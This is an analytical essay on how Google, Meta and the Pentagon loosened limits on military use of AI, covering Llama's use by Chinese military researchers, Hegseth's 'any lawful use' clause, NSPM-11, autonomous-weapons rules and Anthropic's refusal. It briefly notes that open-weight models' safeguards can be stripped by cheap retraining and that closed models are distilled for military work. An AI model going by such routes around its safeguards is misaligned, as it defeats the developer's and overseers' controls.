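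The clearest difference between 2018 and 2025 is how much staff could achieve. In 2018 their protest was followed by the end of a contract and a public pledge. Truthout's *Google Drops Pledge to Not Use AI to Develop Weapons, Surveillance Technologies* (2025) quoted a worker who described a widespread feeling that Google should not be in the "business of war", but Google kept the revision. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee describes trying to stop Google's later deal with the Pentagon, whose terms Google accepted in 2026. The employee persuaded Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to sign a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. The employee also asked Dean, who had signed a pledge against killer robots in 2018, to use his influence against Google's own deal, but doubts that he did. This account comes from the losing side of the dispute, so it is better evidence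 of what staff tried than of why managers refused.

The evidence suggests that the commercial incentive to take military work existed throughout, and that in 2018 staff opposition was strong enough to outweigh it. Competition may well have strengthened that incentive by 2025, but only internal documents from the time could show that competition was decisive.

Academic work has not settled whether competition causes companies to weaken their ethical limits. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) examines Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft through their governance documents, public statements and reports of disputes. Frimpong argues that competition can leave a company's ethics reviewers in place but take away their influence, because schedules get shorter and the reviewers have no power to stop a product. That seems plausible, but all four companies face intense competition,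 so the study has no company under less pressure to compare them with, and Frimpong does not present it as a test of cause and effect. Google also went further than this pattern by changing the written rule, not just the weight that managers gave it.

Google has since described the decision without mentioning rivals. In its next annual progress report, Google (2026) wrote that it had updated the principles to reflect its "latest understanding of the opportunities and risks" of AI.

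### Llama and the Chinese researchers

Meta's limit was part of the licence for its Llama models. Meta publishes the models' weights, the numerical values learned in training. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the models on their own computers and train them further. Meta calls this open source, but the organisation that coined the term does not think Llama qualifies (Fortune, 2024).

Llama 2 users had to accept Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*. Its section on activities that risk death or bodily harm forbade any use related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Meta kept the same words for Llama 3. On its face, this limit was much broader than Google's, because it covered paperwork at a field hospital as well as missiles.

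On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had built a military tool called ChatBIT on an early version of Llama with about 13 billion parameters (Pomfret and Pang, 2024, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*). Some of the six researchers worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). They had trained the model further to answer military questions and to gather and process intelligence, and they hoped to extend it to strategic planning and command decisions. In a separate paper, two researchers at a Chinese state aircraft maker described using Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming an enemy's electronics.

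The PLA may have gained little from this. The researchers wrote that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as the model behind ChatGPT at the time, but they did not explain how they measured performance. They had trained it on only 100,000 records of military dialogue, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean". Pomfret and Pang could not establish whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service. Meta's director of public policy told them that any use of its models by the PLA was unauthorised and contrary to the company's policy.

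Three days later, on 4 November, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US agencies working on defence and national security, and to their private partners. Clegg (2024) gave examples in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*. Oracle was using Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults sooner, and Lockheed Martin was using it to write code and analyse data. Scale AI was adapting it for work much closer to combat, "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities".

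Meta kept its ban on military use. A New York Times report, which appeared as Deccan Herald's *Meta AI models to be now used for US military purposes*, and a Bloomberg report on NDTV both described the change as an exception to the acceptable use policy. The ban remains in the 2025 terms for Llama 4, which are reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB, a public collection of software licences. Meta first extended the exception to Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. In *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*, Kaplan (2025) then added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union. Meta's limit now depends on who the user is rather than what the user does, so under those terms the Italian army could plan an operation with Llama, while the Brazilian army could not use it to schedule truck repairs.

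Clegg and Kaplan both wrote that countries using AI for national security are responsible for using it ethically and lawfully. For these users, Meta therefore handed governments a decision that it used to make in its own policy.

### Why a ban on open weights is hard to enforce

When a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can refuse someone an account, monitor what customers ask for and cut them off. It loses these controls over anyone who downloads the model's published weights. Discussing Llama's military ban, RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, noted that users can modify the model for purposes Meta never intended and that Meta has no practical way to stop them.

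Meta may not even find out how Llama is being used. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, examined the same problem with Chinese models spreading through American companies. Someone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from. The committees' chairmen wrote that users can also strip the safeguards from a powerful Chinese open model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Users can strip Llama's safeguards too, since anyone who has the weights can retrain the model.

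Meta can enforce its licence only through the law. The licence can help restrain a company like Lockheed Martin, which Meta could sue and which has a reputation to protect, but it has almost no effect on a Chinese military institute. So the ban on military use mainly restrained the users Meta had least reason to fear. It resembled a safety rule that binds only one side in a race, although it limited how people used the model, not how carefully Meta built it. To keep a future Llama from the PLA, Meta would have had to stop publishing weights, and that would not have recalled the copies already in circulation.

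Military researchers can also draw on closed models through distillation, a method of training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. This gives them an imitation of some of the stronger model's abilities, whereas downloading open weights gives them the model itself. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report based on a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, describes wide use of distillation. Researchers in a PLA intelligence and cyberwarfare unit wanted help with sensitive military source code but considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries and ran it entirely inside military networks. At a university with close ties to the weapons industry, researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to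 generate training data for monitoring social media, even though Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China.

### How a rival's use became an argument for one's own

Reuters's November story about the PLA's use of Llama probably did not cause Meta's decision, announced three days later, to let the Pentagon use the model. Clegg listed more than a dozen partners, several of which had already built Llama into their work, and Meta could hardly have arranged that in three days. The ChatBIT paper had been public since June, and Reuters had asked Meta about it before publishing, so the story may have affected when and how Meta announced its decision.

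Clegg wrote that China and other competitors were "racing to develop their own open source models", and that one such model would probably become a global standard, as Linux and Android had. He argued that it was better for that standard to be American. He did not mention ChatBIT or address Chinese use of an American model.

But the story changed how the ban looked. Critics of open release could say that Meta was arming China while American contractors who respected the licence couldn't use Llama for military work. William Hannas of Georgetown University told Pomfret and Pang that he didn't see how anyone could keep China "out of the cookie jar". If he is right, a military ban on Llama puts the United States at a disadvantage without stopping China. This strengthens the argument that a rival will use the technology anyway, because China was already using it.

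Whether the argument works depends on what the ban was for. If Meta wanted to prevent anyone from having military AI, the ban had failed and there was little reason to keep it. If Meta did not want its own technology to help kill people, Chinese misuse was irrelevant, just as a doctor who refuses to assist at executions need not change her mind because someone else will. Meta never explained which purpose it had in mind. The reports about the PLA were also a reason to publish fewer weights, but Meta chose to let the Pentagon use them, which fitted its existing strategy.

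That strategy was commercial as well as patriotic. Fortune saw the announcement as part of a fight over which open models the world would build on, and Clegg wrote that wide adoption of American open models "serves both economic and security interests". Llama is free to download, so Meta was unlikely to earn much directly from defence contractors. Instead, Meta stood to gain from more people building on its technology and from a more sympathetic hearing in Washington, where critics were asking whether it should publish its models at all. By September 2025 Meta also had a partnership with the defence company Anduril to develop wearable devices for soldiers. It has continued to argue for open models, signing NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a 2026 industry statement that they can "extend American technological leadership".

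Competition explains more of Meta's decision than of Google's. A change of government does not explain it, because Meta announced the decision the day before the 2024 presidential election and then expanded it under the winner's administration. There is also no sign that Meta had to overcome a staff revolt like the one over Maven. Meta named its rivals, only a few models could win what they were competing for, and letting the armed forces use Llama helped it compete. But a company that wanted influence in Washington for its own sake might have done the same.

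### Chinese armed forces turn to Chinese models

Since then the PLA has needed Llama less and less. A Reuters review of research papers, patents and procurement records, carried by The Jerusalem Post in October 2025, found a dozen PLA tenders that year that mentioned models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The state arms maker Norinco had shown a vehicle running on DeepSeek that could perform combat-support tasks on its own. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours to do the same work. Reuters could not verify that claim or establish whether all of the products existed.

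In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) counted dozens of procurement documents over six months that called for DeepSeek-based tools. These were a tiny share of the notices on the platform, which posts about 25,000 a day. They also found that experts at a PLA artillery academy considered DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small drones and warned that the more compact V3 sometimes gave unstable advice, including assigning targets too aggressively.

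*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related tenders that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets, and many had deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting. The tenders show what the PLA wanted, which may be very different from what it has, and Probasco and colleagues could not tell which ones had led to working systems.

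Prokerala's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises later, more specific notices described in the House committees' report. In May 2026 the PLA asked for comments on a project to run DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and MiniMax models on an internal network with no internet access. In July it specified DeepSeek for a cyber training range meant to support "intelligent attack", and in a separate notice it sought DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records. The committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. They were investigating a threat and recommended tighter restrictions on Chinese models, so they had a strong reason to report such an operation if they had found one.

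This evidence supports part of what Clegg and Hassabis argued. Chinese developers did produce strong open models, and limits on Llama or Google's models would not have stopped the PLA from getting capable AI. The evidence also shows how each country's military plans become a reason for the other's. Probasco and colleagues found that many of the PLA's requests aimed to offset American advantages, particularly at sea and in space, and they cite such requests as reasons for the United States to adopt military AI faster.

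### The companies' case and their critics

The best defence of both companies starts with the many ways armies use software. Google's list predated today's general-purpose models, and Meta's ban, taken literally, stopped a technician from using Llama to find a fault in an aircraft. A company that judges each project separately can help with work like this and still refuse something worse. Unlike technology companies, democratic governments also answer to voters for how they use force. And if the adversary will have comparable AI whatever an American company does, a blanket refusal may leave a democracy weaker without making anyone safer.

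Critics objected mainly to what replaced the old limits. EPIC, an American privacy group, described Google's new wording as vague enough to allow weapons and surveillance in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). In a letter to Pichai published by Senator Markey's office (2025), the signatories accused Google of "seemingly reversing a key promise". *Google has made a dangerous U-turn on AI* (2025), a Bloomberg column republished by TechCentral, criticized Hassabis for presenting the change as inevitable progress. In *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software*, Assaad (2024) argued that Meta's decision appeared to violate its own policy and created a moral dilemma for everyone who uses Llama.

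The complaint about vagueness is strong, even though the 2018 pledge was vague too. If Google built a missile guidance system, outsiders who learned of it could tell that it had broken a promise not to build weapons, but they couldn't tell whether it was right to conclude that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The charge that Google broke a promise is weaker, because it said in 2018 that it might adapt its approach, and it announced the change instead of quietly ignoring the old rule. Still, a pledge to stay out of weapons is most useful when there is pressure to build them, and Google withdrew its pledge as that pressure grew.

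The defence also justifies a smaller change than the one Google made. For instance, the company could have kept a ban on weapons that attack without human approval while allowing more work on logistics and protection against cyberattacks. The former DeepMind employee later proposed a similar compromise for the Pentagon deal in a 25-page document, which included contract language and ways to oversee the military's use of the models. The employee says that experts in military and surveillance law praised the proposal, and that it was sent to Hassabis as a counteroffer Google could make.

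## The Pentagon writes speed and "any lawful use" into its AI policy

Google and Meta chose to drop their limits on military use, but in January 2026 the Pentagon stopped leaving that choice to its suppliers. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, called military AI a race, set deadlines for adopting it, and ordered that contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use", even uses that a developer's policy forbids.

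The talk of a race came from the White House. In January 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI. He also ordered officials to end the Biden administration's measures to regulate advanced models (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan called "Winning the Race", which described a "race to achieve global dominance" and proposed dismantling regulations that slowed companies down. Hegseth then applied the same reasoning to the armed forces.

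### Speed as a rule

The Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Pentagon, sent its senior leaders a six-page AI strategy on 9 January. In it, Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". Most of the memo consists of instructions based on that belief.

The policy instructs the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be ready for military use within 30 days of their public release. The Pentagon must treat this as a "primary procurement criterion" when it buys models. Thirty days leaves little time to install a model on classified networks and test how it behaves with military data. Officials could still hold back a new model, because the rule does not require the Pentagon to use every one. But a supplier that wants two months for military testing will look worse under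 this criterion than one that accepts two weeks.

Hegseth also started seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Another, Open Arsenal, is supposed to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Each service, combatant command and defence agency had 30 days to name at least three projects to follow these, and the Chief Digital and AI Office ranks them by speed and impact. Other required measures cover how quickly projects deploy AI, how much people use it and what it does for their missions. Future funding depends mainly on usage and impact. None of these measures counts accidents. Low impact scores might reveal a tool that often fails, but they might miss one that works for its users and occasionally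 harms someone else.

A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth's examples of "blockers" include "test and evaluation and certification", along with contracting, hiring and data sharing. He told staff to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war". The public memo sets no standard of evidence for waiving a test.

The Pentagon had sought speed before. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) notes that the 2026 strategy was the Pentagon's third such strategy in four years, and that the Biden administration's 2023 version had also pressed for rapid adoption of commercial models. The new one gave much more specific instructions and left out the ethical use of AI.

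Hegseth wrote that the US military already leads its adversaries in adopting AI, and he treated that lead as a reason to hurry. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, however, a bigger lead allows the leader to take more care. Hegseth could still be right if rivals are catching up fast, or if extra testing would use up the lead. But his reasoning has a gap, because he names no rival in the memo and gives no estimate of how far behind any of them is.

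### What "imperfect alignment" means

Hegseth also asked his staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...". People who follow AI safety will probably take "alignment" here to mean AI alignment. If he meant that, he was accepting that the armed forces will sometimes use models that do not reliably do what their operators intend.

Hegseth may simply have been telling offices to go ahead before all of them had agreed. Office workers often use "alignment" to mean agreement on a plan, and the memo uses related words this way elsewhere. Hegseth described his order as "aligned with" the AI Action Plan and told the Chief Digital and AI Office to ensure that existing guidance "aligns with" the memo. The sentences around the disputed one are about learning speed, adoption rates and deployment measures, and do not mention how models behave.

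The memo's wording doesn't establish whether "alignment" means agreement between offices or the alignment of AI systems. The bureaucratic sense is common enough to be plausible and fits the surrounding sentences slightly better, but "the risks of imperfect alignment" would be an odd way to describe a disagreement between offices, and the memo is about AI.

Which meaning Hegseth intended matters less than it might seem, because the offices that have to agree on a project include those that test and certify it. Going ahead without their agreement can therefore also put an unreliable model into use. The list of blockers explicitly includes testing, so it is better evidence of how he weighed speed against safety than the ambiguous sentence is. On either reading, he asserted that one risk was greater than the other without estimating either.

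### Where the "any lawful use" clause came from

The order that matters most to developers is near the end of the memo, in a section on replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

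Suppose a developer's usage policy forbids customers to track individuals with location data bought from advertisers, but the law lets a military agency do so. The agency would have to find another supplier or negotiate an exception, unless its contract with the developer included the "any lawful use" clause, which would already permit the tracking.

The "any lawful use" clause binds the supplier, while the Pentagon's own policies still bind its officers, and Hegseth did not repeal the policy on autonomous weapons. Defense One conflated the clause with those policies when it concluded that military AI need only meet the legal standard for any use of force, instead of a stricter one requiring human control. The worry is still partly justified, because the Pentagon can rewrite or waive its policies without consulting a supplier that has accepted the clause. A developer that signs because current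 policy rules out some use has no protection if that policy changes.

Hegseth put the "any lawful use" clause next to a ban on models with "ideological 'tuning'", which he associated with diversity programmes. He complained that developers' values were getting in the way, and did not defend the clause by pointing to a race. The memo is therefore good evidence that belief in a race lay behind the deadlines, but much weaker evidence that it lay behind the clause. A new administration that disliked being told what to do by technology companies could have written the same clause even if it faced no adversary.

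Competition between suppliers helps the Pentagon enforce the clause. Hegseth told programme managers to buy AI systems with parts that can be replaced "at commercial velocity", and to obtain enough documentation for another company to replace them. This is sensible engineering and protects the Pentagon from suppliers that overcharge, but it also makes it easier to remove a developer that refuses the Pentagon's terms and install a competitor's model. Anthropic soon responded to the clause by refusing to allow two uses of Claude, while several other developers signed.

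### NSPM-11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (5 June 2026) extended much of this approach to the intelligence agencies. In it, Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI, and wrote that America's competitors had meanwhile been using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties".

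Trump gave no examples. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, offers some support. It describes a Russian drone, the V2U, as fully autonomous and free of the ethical and regulatory limits that Western countries observe. But the paper is inconsistent, because it also says that nobody has yet fielded a drone that is truly autonomous from start to finish. Even if rivals are careless, American checks are not necessarily too strict. A government could equally cite that carelessness as a reason to keep its own safeguards, and Trump did promise to accelerate "in line with American values".

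The memorandum's most important rule for developers requires agencies to make sure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that US forces rely on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

The argument for this rule is that a commander cannot plan an operation around software that its maker might switch off halfway through. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, makes a broader argument in his contribution to *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz). He argues that the government depends on models it did not build and cannot replicate, so it uses contracts to get the control it would have if it owned them.

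The rule can make deployed models less safe, though, because a developer that discovers a serious fault in one, such as a way for outsiders to manipulate it, may need permission to repair it. Officials would presumably approve a simple repair quickly, but they might well reject an update that also made the model refuse more requests. The rule also leaves the developer no way to enforce any limits remaining in its contract except going to court.

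A second rule requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, even if the company is only a subcontractor. An agency may grant an exception of up to a year where national security requires it, and must report the exception to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. Commentators largely see the rule as a response to the dispute with Anthropic, but its literal wording is broader. The memorandum's policies also require reliable systems and respect for civil liberties, so a company whose products kept failing tests could lose its contracts too.

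Trump did not say how many refusals make a pattern, or whether declining a contract term during negotiations counts as a refusal. In its client note *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects officials to turn the memorandum's principles into contract requirements, which may make this clearer. Until then, the vagueness probably favours the government, since a cautious supplier will avoid even refusals that might not have counted against it.

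### Whether NSPM-11 adds caution

Klare sees the memorandum as a turn towards caution, and parts of it support that reading. It requires "rigorous" testing and AI systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, meaning that they can be monitored and corrected. Agencies were to plan a test range for national security AI within 90 days and submit standard testing methods for review within 120. This is a real change of emphasis from the earlier memo, which listed testing among the blockers. Klare attributes the change partly to reports of advanced models getting around their guardrails and partly to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic.

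EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion by comparing the memorandum with the one it replaced. Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 came with a framework that prohibited some uses of AI, identified high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk. Trump rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the old memorandum led to "ideological mandates" and dangerous dependence on single suppliers.

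The new civil-liberties duties are weaker. Agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". Unlawful surveillance was already prohibited, though Klare counts the ban on it as a restraint. The ban does not address the hard cases, which are uses that the law permits but many people would still object to. EPIC objects that one passage refers to the privacy of "American citizens", when the constitution also protects many non-citizens. The memorandum creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so its protections depend on officials applying the rules to themselves.

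EPIC's criticism may prove too strong on one point, because Trump also ordered a new policy for governing AI in national security systems within 90 days. That policy is supposed to be consistent, where appropriate, with the rules for civilian agencies, and it could restore some of what he removed.

Horowitz thinks the memorandum keeps more of Biden's policy than it changes. Both make commanders responsible for how they use AI. For him, the bigger problem is whether people trust this White House to do what the memorandum says. Nguyen believes the administration treats both speed and safeguards as necessary, but in his view the memorandum doesn't settle whether the developer, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what AI may lawfully do. He wants Congress to decide.

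Klare and EPIC are looking at different kinds of safeguard. The memorandum's safeguards mostly cover AI that fails, that an enemy tampers with or that a supplier withdraws, and much less what the government does with AI that works. For example, it defines "steerability" as the ability to shape a system's behaviour towards "a given set of objectives", which is close to what Korinek and Balwit call direct alignment. One would expect this pattern from a competitive buyer, who wants a dependable product and gains nothing from limits on using it. But one would also expect it from any government that dislikes being constrained, so it does not show that competition was the cause.

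### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, sets the Pentagon's own limits on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Its central rule is that the people who command and operate a weapon must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" over its use of force.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) says the directive does not require a human "in the loop", meaning a person who picks or approves each target, though people often assume it does. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) also says US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. Human judgment can mean deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon that then finds its own targets, and what counts as "appropriate" varies with the weapon and the situation. Yet in June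 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", which contradicts the directive's own definition of an autonomous weapon.

The directive distinguishes weapons by who selects the target.

| Type of weapon | Example | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous: an operator selects the target | A drone sent to attack one particular column of tanks | Not required |
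| Operator-supervised autonomous: the weapon selects, and an operator can stop it | A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while the crew watches | Not required for defending bases, crewed vessels or deployed drones against objects; otherwise required |
| Autonomous without supervision | A drone that searches an area for any tank of a given model | Required, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jamming |

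When the directive requires a senior review, three officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intends or, if it cannot, will break off the attack or ask for instructions. All weapons under the directive, including semi-autonomous ones, need realistic testing against an enemy who adapts. AI in these weapons must also follow the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles, which the January memo did not mention. The directive does not cover cyber operations.

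Rivalry was a factor in this policy well before Hegseth took office. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials have said the United States might be compelled to develop autonomous weapons if its competitors did. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need".

The January memo may have created another way to avoid the review. The review is required by a directive, not a statute, so on a literal reading the Barrier Removal Board could waive it too. The under secretary for research and engineering, who sets up the board, is also one of the officials who approve weapons for development. *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, part of the defence act for 2026, requires the secretary to tell the defence committees of any waiver within 30 days and explain why it was needed and how long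 it will last. The board cannot waive that duty, but it is less certain whether a waiver the board granted on its own authority would count as one "under" the directive.

### The update due in September

In NSPM-11 Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, still described the update as pending on 24 July. It is unclear whether Hegseth met the deadline or what he changed, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to the rules. By law he must report any change and his reasons to the defence committees within 30 days, but that does not oblige him to tell the public.

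Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the timetable in a letter to Hegseth a week after Trump set it. Gallego (2026) warned that hastily fielded weapons could kill American troops or civilians in allied countries, and that adversaries might cause such accidents on purpose. If a rival tricked an American weapon into killing people in a country that hosts US forces, that country might close its bases or airspace to them. Supporters of speed will find this argument for caution hard to dismiss because it comes from rivalry itself and grows stronger the more hostile the rival is. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed the danger. About a week later, he told NOTUS that Hegseth's office had not replied.

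Others were less worried. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology may be out of date within six months, and that the United States must be able to respond to whatever its adversaries introduce. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, trusted the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons. It is plausible that they would object to faults that could lose battles, but Gallego was also asking about faults that hurt bystanders.

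An update to the directive could tighten the rules. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover both the drones and the software that chooses targets and directs them. Otherwise, it argues, the directive could fail to cover the part of the system where the decision to kill is made. CSIS also wants the armed forces to experiment with autonomy much sooner, citing what Russia is learning in Ukraine, so supporters of speed do not always want looser rules.

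Congress may take part of this decision away from the Pentagon. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. The draft does not define those levels, but if Congress passed it, neither a new directive nor the Barrier Removal Board could remove the requirement. The law would also narrow the uses a supplier accepts when it agrees to "any lawful use".

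### The Autonomous Warfare Command

While the Pentagon was revising the rules, it was also building an organisation to use the weapons. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group began in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million, and CSIS puts the request for the 2027 financial year at roughly $54 billion, about 240 times as much. This weakens Scharre's argument that military AI receives too little money for an arms race, although much of the request would presumably go to drones rather than AI.

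On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a timetable, issued on 30 November, under which the Pentagon intends to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command in initial operation by 1 October. Such a command needs authorisation from Congress, but the officials in charge wrote that Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if legislation does not come. They defined the command's mission as integrating the forces and industry to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable unmanned systems.

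Hegseth wants the Autonomous Warfare Command to have "service-like authorities", which would presumably let it develop and buy weapons as well as use them. The 2023 directive would require its commander to use autonomous weapons only in the ways the Pentagon had tested and approved. But the duty to test weapons and submit them for review falls on the services, the defence agencies and one existing command, US Special Operations Command. Unless the updated directive adds the Autonomous Warfare Command to that list, the organisation with the most reason to field autonomous weapons quickly could develop them without being required to test them or submit them for review itself.

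## Anthropic refuses two military uses of Claude

On 26 February 2026, Anthropic refused to accept the "any lawful use" clause that Hegseth had ordered into Pentagon contracts about seven weeks earlier. The company already supplied the armed forces and had offered to drop most of its restrictions on how they could use Claude, but it kept its bans on fully autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

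### What Anthropic had already allowed

The Pentagon began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, describes what followed, and neither side disputed most of its account. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security work. In July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

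Anthropic gave the Pentagon a looser usage policy than it gave its commercial customers. By January 2026 the policy allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It had always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use. The Pentagon did not treat the exclusions as a danger at the time. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

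The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". The January memo later extended this demand to all suppliers. Anthropic agreed to remove most of the restrictions but not the last two. From December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

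### The Maduro raid

On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Press reports later said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence contractor whose software used Claude, about its technology's role in the raid. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes how the episode came up in court. Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood.

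The Pentagon's evidence is thin. Lin found nothing in the Pentagon's records to show whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the legality of the operation or something else. Michael identified no attempt to stop the use of Claude. The government also accepts that, before the Pentagon took any action against Anthropic, Amodei told it that the company had no objection.

The public evidence does not establish what Claude did in the raid. A mission to capture a foreign leader would not normally cross either red line, and Michael himself wrote that Anthropic's terms clearly permitted the use. The episode mattered because it damaged trust. A supplier that cannot see how customers use its product can find out whether they are keeping to the contract only by asking, but an officer who depends on it may take the question as a warning. The raid cannot have started the dispute,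 because the Pentagon had demanded "all lawful uses" the previous autumn.

### The ultimatum and the refusal

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. According to an account by Anthropic's head of policy, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

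Amodei refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. He called Hegseth's threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a security risk and the other as essential to security.

The contradiction is not quite complete, because a supplier that an army distrusts is most dangerous when the army cannot do without its product. But a designation would end the Pentagon's use of Claude, while the Defense Production Act would force Anthropic to keep supplying it.

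Trump acted before the deadline, and the Pentagon's formal orders followed over the next week.

| Date | Issued by | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February, 3:47 p.m. | Trump, on Truth Social | All federal agencies must stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out |
| 27 February, just over an hour later | Hegseth, on X | The Pentagon will designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and military contractors may not do any business with it |
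| 3 March | Hegseth, in formal determinations | Anthropic is a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws |
| 5 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer | All parts of the Pentagon must remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |

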